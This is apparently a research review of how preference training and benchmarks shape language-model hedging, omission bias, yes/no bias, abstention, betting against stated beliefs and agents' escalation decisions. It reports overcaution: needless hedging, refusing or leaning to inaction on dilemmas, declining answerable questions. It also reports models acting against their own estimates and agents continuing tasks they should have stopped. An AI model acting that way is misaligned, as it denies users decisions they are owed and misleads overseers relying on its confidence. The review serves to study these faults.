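Liang and colleagues then found that in training pairs labelled by model judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common. Longer answers might explain part of the increase, since judges often favour them and they have more room for hedges.

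The added hedging may have been an improvement. The judges had flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as containing something that was not in the image, and when a model is wrong that often, "there appears to be a dog" is a fairer statement than "there is a dog". Hedges would be most useful if they appeared mainly on the false claims, but counting them cannot show whether they did.

Human raters seem to slightly prefer plain statements to hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure" and "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text with a weakener was chosen roughly 47% of the time. Strengtheners were also slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%), so the raters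 did not favor expressions of certainty.

A reward model trained on these datasets penalized weakeners much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that opened in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the pairwise formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners corresponds to raters preferring the plain version 99.7% of the time. The replies were fragments such as "I think it's", unlike the full texts in the training data, and this may have distorted the scores. Zhou and colleagues tested only one open-source reward model, so the result does not show how OpenAI's or Anthropic's private reward models score a hedge.

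The language models changed in the direction we would expect from these scores. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one trained on example conversations, and one also trained with RLHF. They also compared base and chat versions of Llama 2. When asked how certain they were, the versions without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the versions with RLHF used more strengtheners. The RLHF versions' confidence was unwarranted, as only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct in the study's main test of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

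It is not clear why the two studies had opposite results. One used model judges and the other mostly human ratings, the tasks were different, and the models date from different years. A judge comparing an answer with an image may also be more lenient towards a hedged false claim, whereas a hedged answer is less useful to someone who wants to know a capital city. Nobody has yet tested these factors separately.

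### Why exam marks reward guessing

Besides training on preferences, developers train models on questions with checkable answers and compare finished models by their scores on such questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores more on average than declining. If wrong answers are penalized, declining scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below the break-even point. The same training method could therefore teach a model to guess or to hold back, depending on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests is not enough, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing, and they want those benchmarks to change their scoring.

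The strength of this argument about incentives depends on how much a developer relies on right-or-wrong marking. The argument also concerns abstention more than tone. Such marking discourages a model from leaving a question unanswered but gives it no reason to sound certain, because a grader who accepts "Nouakchott" as the capital of Mauritania will normally accept "probably Nouakchott" too. Raters, by contrast, respond to how an answer sounds. A model trained on both marks and ratings could easily learn to answer every question while hedging many of its answers, much as Claude did in Yuan and colleagues' social prompts, where it usually favoured one reading but said "maybe".

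### A preference for doing nothing

The best-known evidence that training makes models hold back concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. The main finding of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is that models had a stronger omission bias than people.

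The first of four studies by Cheung and colleagues compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and 13 of the dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas, but in the moral ones they usually endorsed inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose to help about half the time when helping required a change of course, as people did. When helping meant carrying on as before, the models chose it 99.25% of the time, while people still chose it about half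 the time.

The second study, with 474 people, reworded the moral dilemmas and found another bias, which was that most of the models leaned towards answering "no". Their advice could therefore flip with the wording. In 404 Media's example, a person is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The third study compared the models with 491 people and found both biases in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, 404 Media reports.

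In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came, "paradoxically", from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

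An insurer would notice omission bias if it changed whether claims are paid by default. Suppose a model must approve each payment, and it declines to approve a doubtful claim. The insurer then switches to paying every claim unless the model stops it, and the model declines to stop the same claim. The claimant now gets the money, although the evidence has not changed. A test that counted only hedges and abstentions would not detect this bias, because the model decided the claim under both systems.

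### Newer models and the word "no"

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) retested omission bias with 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will put it down if the driver agrees. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Answering "yes" both times, which Lee and colleagues call action bias, is equally inconsistent. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

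| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected the 218 dilemmas by having a model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of philosopher, and keeping those where its answers differed. The eight models in the main experiment answered "no" to both on average 30% of the time for the selected dilemmas and 12% for a sample of those left out.

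The table is also evidence against the idea that chatbot training produces a fixed amount of omission bias. Both Llama models are chat versions from the same generation, but the smaller one answered "no" to both more than four times as often as the larger one. GPT-4o, one of the models in which Cheung and colleagues had found the bias, slightly favoured action here, as did Grok 4.3.

In Lee and colleagues' questions, "no" always means doing nothing, so a model that simply tends to say "no" will also look as if it prefers inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier generation of models leaned towards "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%.

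Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes with 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it. If p₊ is the chance that the model endorses the course when endorsing it means saying "yes", and p₋ the chance when it means saying "no", the bias is

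b = p₊ − p₋

A model with a settled view scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, which means it almost always said "no" regardless of what "no" stood for. Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of the score to the word and −0.21 to its position. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced the words, the model had no clear tendency to reject the proposal. Some of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues measured in the same model may therefore be a habit of saying "no".

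Some newer models lean towards the affirmative instead. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the simple comparison, but when Huang used neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on the same scale, the largest such preference of any model tested. Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured the affirmative. Whatever made the models of 2024 lean towards "no" has therefore not had the same effect on all later models.

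Reasoning before answering also reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step cut the average rate of answering "no" to both from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of answering "yes" to both from 6% to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the rate of "no" to both to 40%. They suggest that models that have already answered "no" then justify that answer.

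### Refusing, softening and leaving undecided

People often confuse three kinds of caution. A model may refuse a harmful request, such as writing a false invoice for an insurance claim. It may soften its tone, as in "the policy probably does not cover this". Or it may avoid making a decision, as in "coverage may depend on the circumstances". Developers clearly want models to refuse harmful requests. It is much less clear that they want models to avoid deciding ordinary claims, and a model could learn one behavior without the other.

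Refusal and evasion don't always occur together. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* counted them separately when it put two classic dilemmas to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever kills one person to save several. In the footbridge dilemma, saving them requires pushing a man to his death. An "evasive" reply discussed how hard such choices are without answering "yes" or "no", and a "refusal" declined to engage at all.

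| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

On the footbridge dilemma, o1-mini refused far more often than GPT-4o but was slightly less evasive. A score that combined refusals and evasiveness would have shown only that o1-mini was more cautious. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, and the experiment asked the question in only one way, so the table cannot show what caused the refusals.

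A model can also soften its tone and still make a choice. Huang had models state in their own words what they would do in each dilemma, and two model judges recorded the decision. Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The models could have talked around the question, though the task did ask for a decision.

The distinction is less sharp for readers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer for nearly 90% of the plain and strengthened openings, but chose to look it up for about 90% of the weakened ones. A claims handler who reacts the same way to "probably not covered" will review the file, at the insurer's expense, even though the model decided the claim without requesting a review.

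Researchers could test how far one kind of caution spreads to the others by training separate copies of one model, one to refuse harmful requests, another to soften its tone and a third to abstain when a fact is missing. All the copies would then take the same tests, which would include claims shown both with and without the invoice needed to decide them. If the copy trained on refusals also failed to decide more of the claims that included the invoice, safety training would be causing indecision. If it declined only harmful requests, developers would have to look for another cause.

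### What developers ask for

Developers' published guidance on model behavior does not ask for general caution. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns that being too cautious carries real risks, just as being harmful does. Its examples of overcaution include adding needless caveats and refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, to state its views honestly even when they are unwelcome, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. Claude may openly decline to answer, because a reader can see that no answer has been given. Anthropic draws much the same line between abstaining and hedging as the insurer would.

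In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model not to commit in some cases. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default present the main positions and keep its opinion to itself, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that someone can later reverse. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

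OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking leaves open when a model should hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If they were worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, hedging would never be the best policy. A model that was more than 50% likely to be right would do better to answer confidently, and otherwise it should not answer. If a confident error instead cost 4 points, the expected scores would be

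confident answer: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Hedging would then be best when p was between 50% and 75%. So under OpenAI's ranking, a hedge can be the best choice only if a confident mistake is much worse than a hedged one, which may be true of medical advice but is rarely true of trivia. OpenAI also wants models to decide whether to ask a clarifying question by weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of interrupting the user, which is consistent with the cost rule.

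These documents are statements of intent. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but a model can fall short of the text it was trained on, and raters or judges can reward behaviour other than what the text describes. Nobody had instructed the model to produce the hedges that Liang and colleagues' judges favoured.

### What has been shown causally

Liang and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that preference training can increase hedging, because they trained the model themselves and measured its hedging before and after. Training on the preference pairs made one small image model hedge more, but this may not have been because the judges preferred hedged answers, since the preferred answers may have differed in other ways too. Someone could test this by repeating the training with the hedges edited out of the preferred answers.

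Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 that others had trained. Because the versions share a base model, the comparison is good evidence that something in the chatbot tuning produced the two biases. Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always produce them. But chatbot tuning includes example conversations, preference training and safety training, and the comparison does not show which was responsible. A base model may also continue the text of a question instead of making a decision, so its lack of bias is hard to interpret.

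Zhou and colleagues' comparison of three versions of GPT-3 comes closer to isolating a single training stage, since only the version with RLHF shifted towards confident language. OpenAI may have changed other things between releases, though, and the models are now several generations old. Raters slightly disliked weakeners, which makes RLHF a plausible cause, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on data without this bias to see whether the shift disappeared.

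For the large commercial models of 2026, the effect of training on hedging is still only an inference from these cases. Outsiders can compare finished models, as Lee and colleagues and Huang did, but usually not the versions before and after each stage of training. FutureSearch's explanation of the New York forecast, that preference training might have led Opus 4.6 to discount its own arithmetic, is also unconfirmed because nobody has tested the same question on a version of the model without that training.

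## Why do models act against their own estimates?

In some experiments, models act sensibly on estimates that are too high. In others, they give a reasonable estimate and then act in a way that doesn't fit it. Either fault can lead to the same wrong decision, but better calibration would fix only the first.

### Three places where a decision can fail

Under the cost rule, a decision has three steps. The model estimates its chance of being right, judges whether that chance is high enough given the costs, and acts on that judgment. For the insurer whose reviews cost $5 and errors cost $20, the threshold is 75%, so a claim on which the model's actual chance of being right is 60% should go to a reviewer. The three models in the table all decide the claim themselves instead.

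| Faulty step | On this claim | Over many claims |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The model puts its chance at 85% | Decisions follow stated confidence, but the model is right less often than it states |
| Judgment | The model puts its chance at 60% and treats anything above 50% as enough | Decisions follow stated confidence, with the cut-off in the wrong place |
| Action | The model puts its chance at 60%, concludes that the claim needs a review, and decides it | Decisions don't follow the model's own conclusions |

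The insurer could not tell these models apart from a log of decided and escalated claims alone. It would also need their estimates, the true outcomes and some variation in the costs. Each fault can also make a model too cautious. In the New York turnout forecast that FutureSearch described, the fault was in the estimate, because Opus 4.6 discounted its own arithmetic before it had a probability to act on.

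### How far confidence drives abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and no way to decline. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to the option it chose, rather than by asking how sure it was. These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers flattened them with a correction fitted on another 1,000 questions.

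They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time, although every question had a right answer among the options. Confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The researchers described the relationship with a curve:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, τ measures how gradual the switch is, and σ is the S-shaped function that reward models use. For GPT-4o, T was 77% and τ was about 20 percentage points. That threshold happens to be close to the insurer's 75%, but the model switches gradually around it. At 97% confidence the curve still gives a 27% chance of abstaining, and at 57% confidence it gives a 27% chance of answering.

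GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only from 64% to 69%. On the calibration questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). If it did so equally well on the main questions, answering only the 43% on which it was most confident would have raised its accuracy to at least 80%. GPT-4o's confidence therefore influenced its choice to abstain, but the model used it poorly.

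To test for causation, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They compared 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with 25 on which it barely did, and took the average difference in activity. They added this difference to the model's activity on new questions or subtracted it. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without intervention, 7% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. They attributed 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that converts confidence into abstention.

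The experiment shows that the pattern affects abstention, but its split between the two causes is less convincing. The researchers defined confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, both when they built the pattern and when they measured its effect. So a pattern that only discouraged the model from picking the fifth option, abstaining, could have produced similar figures.

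In the last experiment the researchers set the threshold themselves, telling the models to abstain if they were less than, say, 70% confident. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and the threshold mattered about as much as its confidence. But it was much stricter than its instructions. The stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × C − 97.6

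At 80% confidence this comes to 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained when it should have answered. When told to answer if more than 75% sure, it would have needed about 96% confidence to have an even chance of answering. This is a fault in the judgment step, because the model had a usable estimate but applied the wrong cut-off.

DeepSeek followed the stated thresholds most closely. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the most effective. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their conclusion that confidence drives abstention therefore applies to models and prompts that produce a fair number of abstentions.

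### A default of "can't answer"

Earlier work on one model suggests how something other than an estimate can trigger an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it answered questions about people. Features representing "can't answer" were active by default, and familiar names activated other features that suppressed them. The model could therefore name Michael Jordan's sport, but declined to name one for the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said Batkin played chess.

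When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that recognising his name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a correct answer. Checking whether the model could recall any of his papers would have been more useful than checking whether it recognised his name.

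### Invented market data

Aggarwal found that data that looks relevant can have a similar effect. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, played an assistant whose client wanted to know whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The model could answer with a probability, search the web (which held nothing about the future) or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. Any answer counted as a commitment. The share rose in half of the 40 cases.

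| What the model saw | Commitment rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The last row shows that the models ignored obviously irrelevant data. Aggarwal therefore ran a second experiment, on 24 other cases, using data that the models could not tell was false. The false figures came from the same asset on another date, adjusted to agree with one another.

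| Panel | Commitment rate |
|---|---|
| Short, real | 24.5% |
| Full, real | 37.6% |
| Full, with invented indicators but real prices | 38.3% |
| Full, with everything invented except the asset's name | 36.8% |

Aggarwal calls the first of these conditions "no panel", but it included the price, its change over a week and two indicators. The experiment therefore compares a long invented panel with a short real one, and does not show what an invented panel adds to a question asked with no data. In a separate test that varied the number of indicators, seven models never committed when they saw none, but committed 5% of the time with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

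Real and invented panels unsurprisingly had the same effect, since the models could not tell them apart and real indicators hardly predict prices over such short periods. A model that wrongly trusted technical indicators would also respond to both panels equally, but its error would be in its estimate. Aggarwal argues that the error is in the decision to act, because the models' stated probabilities barely moved. Their average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points, while the commitment rate rose by 48 points. The models could also read the panels. When a panel settled the question, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they almost always answered and were 99.9% accurate.

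The evidence from stated probabilities is weaker than it looks, though, because models were asked for a probability only when they chose to answer. The figure of 4.7 points therefore rests on about 30 answers out of 480, and nobody knows what probabilities the models that declined would have given. In the test that varied the number of indicators, the average edge that models reported in predicting the price rose from 2.0 to 14.1, which suggests that having more indicators did change their estimates.

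Many of the commitments were also close to 50%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% lowers the commitment rate with a full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. An answer of 55% is not far wrong for a question that is close to a coin flip, and the prompt set no penalty for a wrong answer, so the models had no threshold to apply. The answers scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% (a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250). But there were only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, mostly predicting that recent price trends would continue. The same predictions might have scored better in a different period.

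In the most useful experiment, Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting. With the full panel, they called the question unknowable 90% of the time, and then answered fewer than 1% of those questions. The overall commitment rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. Aggarwal concludes that the models have the right judgment but don't consult it. In terms of the three steps, the models seem to have skipped the judgment without the instruction, rather than overruled it, since they nearly always acted on it once they had written it down.

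### Which models did this?

Few of the twelve models behaved like the average. The table shows six of them. Its last column gives results from a further set of questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, with panels about as long as the short panel in the second experiment.

| Model | Short real panel | Full real panel | Invented indicators | Crypto, sports and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
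| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | at least 88% | at least 88% | at least 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

The three Claude models account for about three quarters of the difference between the short and full panels. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also responded weakly to the full panel. GPT-5.4 committed regardless of which panel it saw, and four models never committed in the second experiment, although one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave unreadable replies. For the Claude models combined, commitment was 11 points higher with invented indicators than with real ones. This difference disappeared when Aggarwal invented the whole panel, so it may have been due to chance.

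How often a model committed in one experiment was also a poor predictor of how often it committed in another. Claude Opus 4.8 committed 0% of the time with a short panel but 86.1% of the time on the other questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often committed with a full panel but never did on the other questions. General ability does not explain these differences either, because GPT-5.4 and its smaller version behaved alike, and Haiku committed less often on the other questions than the larger Claude models did.

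### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to decline unknowable questions. The 540 synthetic training cases mostly concerned dice, coins, jars and timers, and none mentioned shares. Half of the unknowable cases included an impressive-looking but useless panel of data. Aggarwal paired these with cases where the panel contained the answer, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

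On the 40 share questions, the trained model never committed, even with a full panel, though with so few cases its true rate of committing could be as high as 9%. It still answered every question that the panel settled. In six training runs, Youden's J was between 0.62 and 1.00 on cryptocurrencies and at least 0.75 on sports and weather.

Aggarwal tested whether the model had learned to decline questions about the future. The test used answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unknowable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined none of the questions about the future and all of those about the present.

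The training failed when the model had to answer with only a decision and a probability. In the main run, J fell to 0.54 on cryptocurrencies, 0.04 on sports and −0.08 on weather. Instead of declining, the model usually requested a web search, which was useless but did not count as a commitment. A variant trained without the 24 sports cases did worse. In one of its four runs, it committed on all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, and its probabilities averaged 18.5 points away from 50%.

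According to Aggarwal, the model declines correctly only when the format gives it room to reason. This fits one of the two prompts on which it did well, which had a space for thinking before the answer. But the other, used for the 40 share questions, put the line for reasoning after the decision, too late to influence it, so something else about the format may matter.

The short format also made the model's estimates less accurate. When versions trained on all 540 cases answered answerable questions, they averaged 84% confidence but were right only 57% of the time. The training examples had used just two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no", so none of them showed moderate confidence. An insurer that trained a model this way might improve its escalations but get less reliable confidence figures.

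### Betting against a stated belief

Betting gives a stricter test of whether a model acts on its estimate, because a probability and a price together determine the best bet. Suppose a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. A person who puts the event's probability at b expects to gain b − m dollars by buying the contract, so they should buy if b is above m and bet against the event if b is below m, even if the event is likely. For example, someone who gives the event a 70% chance should bet against it if the contract costs 80 cents.

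Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave seven models $100 to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured each model's belief, either by asking for a probability or by reading the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". They then showed it the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side its belief favored, given the odds, more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models' rate was often below 50%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

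Poor arithmetic does not fully explain why models act against their own estimates. Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin at a market price of 25 or 75 cents for heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time, including when they had to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, which at 25 cents means staking a third of their money on heads.

The models may also have used the market's odds as evidence. A model that estimated an event's chance at 70% could reasonably lower its estimate when given a market price of 40 cents. But it should still have bet on the event unless its estimate fell below 40%. Learning from the price can therefore justify a smaller bet, or none, but not usually a bet on the other side.

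A simpler mistake, ignoring the price, could explain some of the bets. A model that estimates a 70% chance of an event might bet on it at 80 cents because the event is more likely than not. The coin test could not reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

Pal and colleagues found a smaller mismatch when models could look up an answer. The models gave their confidence on trivia questions in one conversation and answered the same questions in another, where they could use a search tool if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent across the experiments, with an average correlation of 0.17. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven models.

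### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a different conclusion. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined, and saw the results of any work it accepted.

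Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. But most of each model's decisions could be predicted from whether its stated confidence was above a cut-off. Barkan and colleagues let this cut-off vary with the model's winnings so far, and found that all the models were somewhat averse to risk. They conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the estimates, and that the inaccurate estimates caused the poor results.

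This is most convincing for models that declined many contracts. If a model accepts nearly everything, a very low cut-off will match its decisions whatever the reason for them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a better test because it went from accepting most contracts to about half. Its confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do, yet its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit.

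The two studies may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision in the same conversation, so a model could base one on the other, while Pal and colleagues' search test used separate conversations. Aggarwal's models also acted more consistently after writing down a judgment. But asking for an estimate is not always enough, since Wu and colleagues' exam results clearly improved only when each step had its own prompt. The tasks also differed, and comparing a belief with a market price is harder than deciding whether a job is worth trying.

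Bad estimates may come partly from how models learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses a simplified version of a language model's final layer. It shows that storing a passage with k equally likely next words takes about k times as much of the model's capacity as storing a passage with only one, and that the model learns it more slowly. "Ambiguity" here means many possible next words, not unknown odds. For a choice between "approve" and "deny", k is only 2, so the effect should be small. The theory also doesn't predict whether a model's confidence will be too high or too low.

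### Is the stated number the real estimate?

All of this assumes that models report their actual estimates. If they don't, a model that bets against its stated belief may be acting on an estimate it did not report. The Google DeepMind researchers take this possibility seriously, noting that models' stated confidence is often much too high, while confidence measured from output probabilities did help predict behaviour in their study. Barkan and colleagues reply that stated confidence predicted their models' decisions well, which would be odd if it were unrelated to the real estimate. Their reply holds for the contracts in their own study, but not for Pal and colleagues' bets.

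Offering a model the same bet at many prices would help show whether a single estimate explains its choices. Suppose a model reports 70% but bets on the event at every price below 40 cents and against it at every price above. Its bets then fit an estimate of 40%, and the error may be in the reported 70%. If it switches back and forth as the price rises, no single estimate can explain its bets. Pal and colleagues used only the market price for each question, so they could not find the price at which a model switched sides. Their models usually bet on the same side whether the goal was to maximise money or its logarithm, so the choices were not random.

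An insurer could measure how much each fault costs by having a simple program apply the 75% rule to the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 claims. It reports 80% confidence on 50 claims and 60% on the other 50, and decides all 100.

| Method | Claims decided | Claims reviewed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | 100 | 0 | $800 |
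| The program uses stated confidence | 50 | 50 | $650 |
| The program uses accurate confidence | 0 | 100 | $500 |

Half of the $300 the model wastes comes from overconfidence, and the other half comes from deciding claims that it should have sent to a reviewer, given its own stated confidence. To find out whether the model misplaces its cut-off or ignores its estimate in those cases, the insurer could vary the price of a review. A model with a misplaced cut-off should still escalate more claims as reviews get cheaper, whereas a model that ignores its estimate might not. The insurer could also state the odds, as Wu and colleagues did with their prize boxes. Their models usually chose correctly there, which suggests that the problem on exam questions began before the final choice.

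Aggarwal made a similar comparison with six open models on a mixture of answerable and unknowable questions. Applying a cut-off to the models' reported edge sorted the questions correctly 83.7% of the time, while the models' own choices were right 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% if web searches are left out. The comparison favors the cut-off, because Aggarwal picked the one that worked best on the same questions. Even so, the models' reports seem to have contained information that their choices did not reflect. If the reported number predicts a model's errors, an insurer can use it without knowing whether it is the model's real estimate.

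## When do agents stop, ask or hand a decision to a person?

Many language models readily escalate a decision when asked outright whether to act or escalate, but they often continue tasks they should have stopped. This contrast is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested the same models in both situations. Continuing despite doubt matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may send a payment or cancel a flight before anyone reads its reply.

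### What changes when a model acts

Suppose the insurer gives an agent a whole claim to settle. The agent opens the file, finds the policy, requests a repair estimate, calculates the payment, sends the money and writes to the claimant. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that each step contains a hidden decision about whether to escalate to a person, because an agent that makes a tool call (a request to another program, such as a payment system) has chosen not to ask first.

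Mistakes also carry forward. If the agent opens the wrong policy, it will calculate the wrong payment even if its arithmetic is correct. If each step of a task has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance of getting every step right is 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents' performance falls sharply as tasks require longer sequences of interdependent actions. A doubt too small to justify asking a question about a single answer may therefore justify asking one near the start of a long task.

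Pausing also delays work, since an agent that stops with a question just after everyone has gone home gets nothing done overnight. Anthropic's guidance to pause mainly before destructive actions would limit these delays, because few actions seem to be irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, and Claude itself classified 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those would interrupt someone about once in 125 calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, though, and the share of irreversible calls may be higher in a department that sends out payments.

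### Asked outright

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an explicit choice between acting and escalating. Their cases came from records of real decisions:

- whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking;
- whether a lender approved a loan;
- whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic;
- which of two films a viewer rated more highly.

They also used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a check. The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families.

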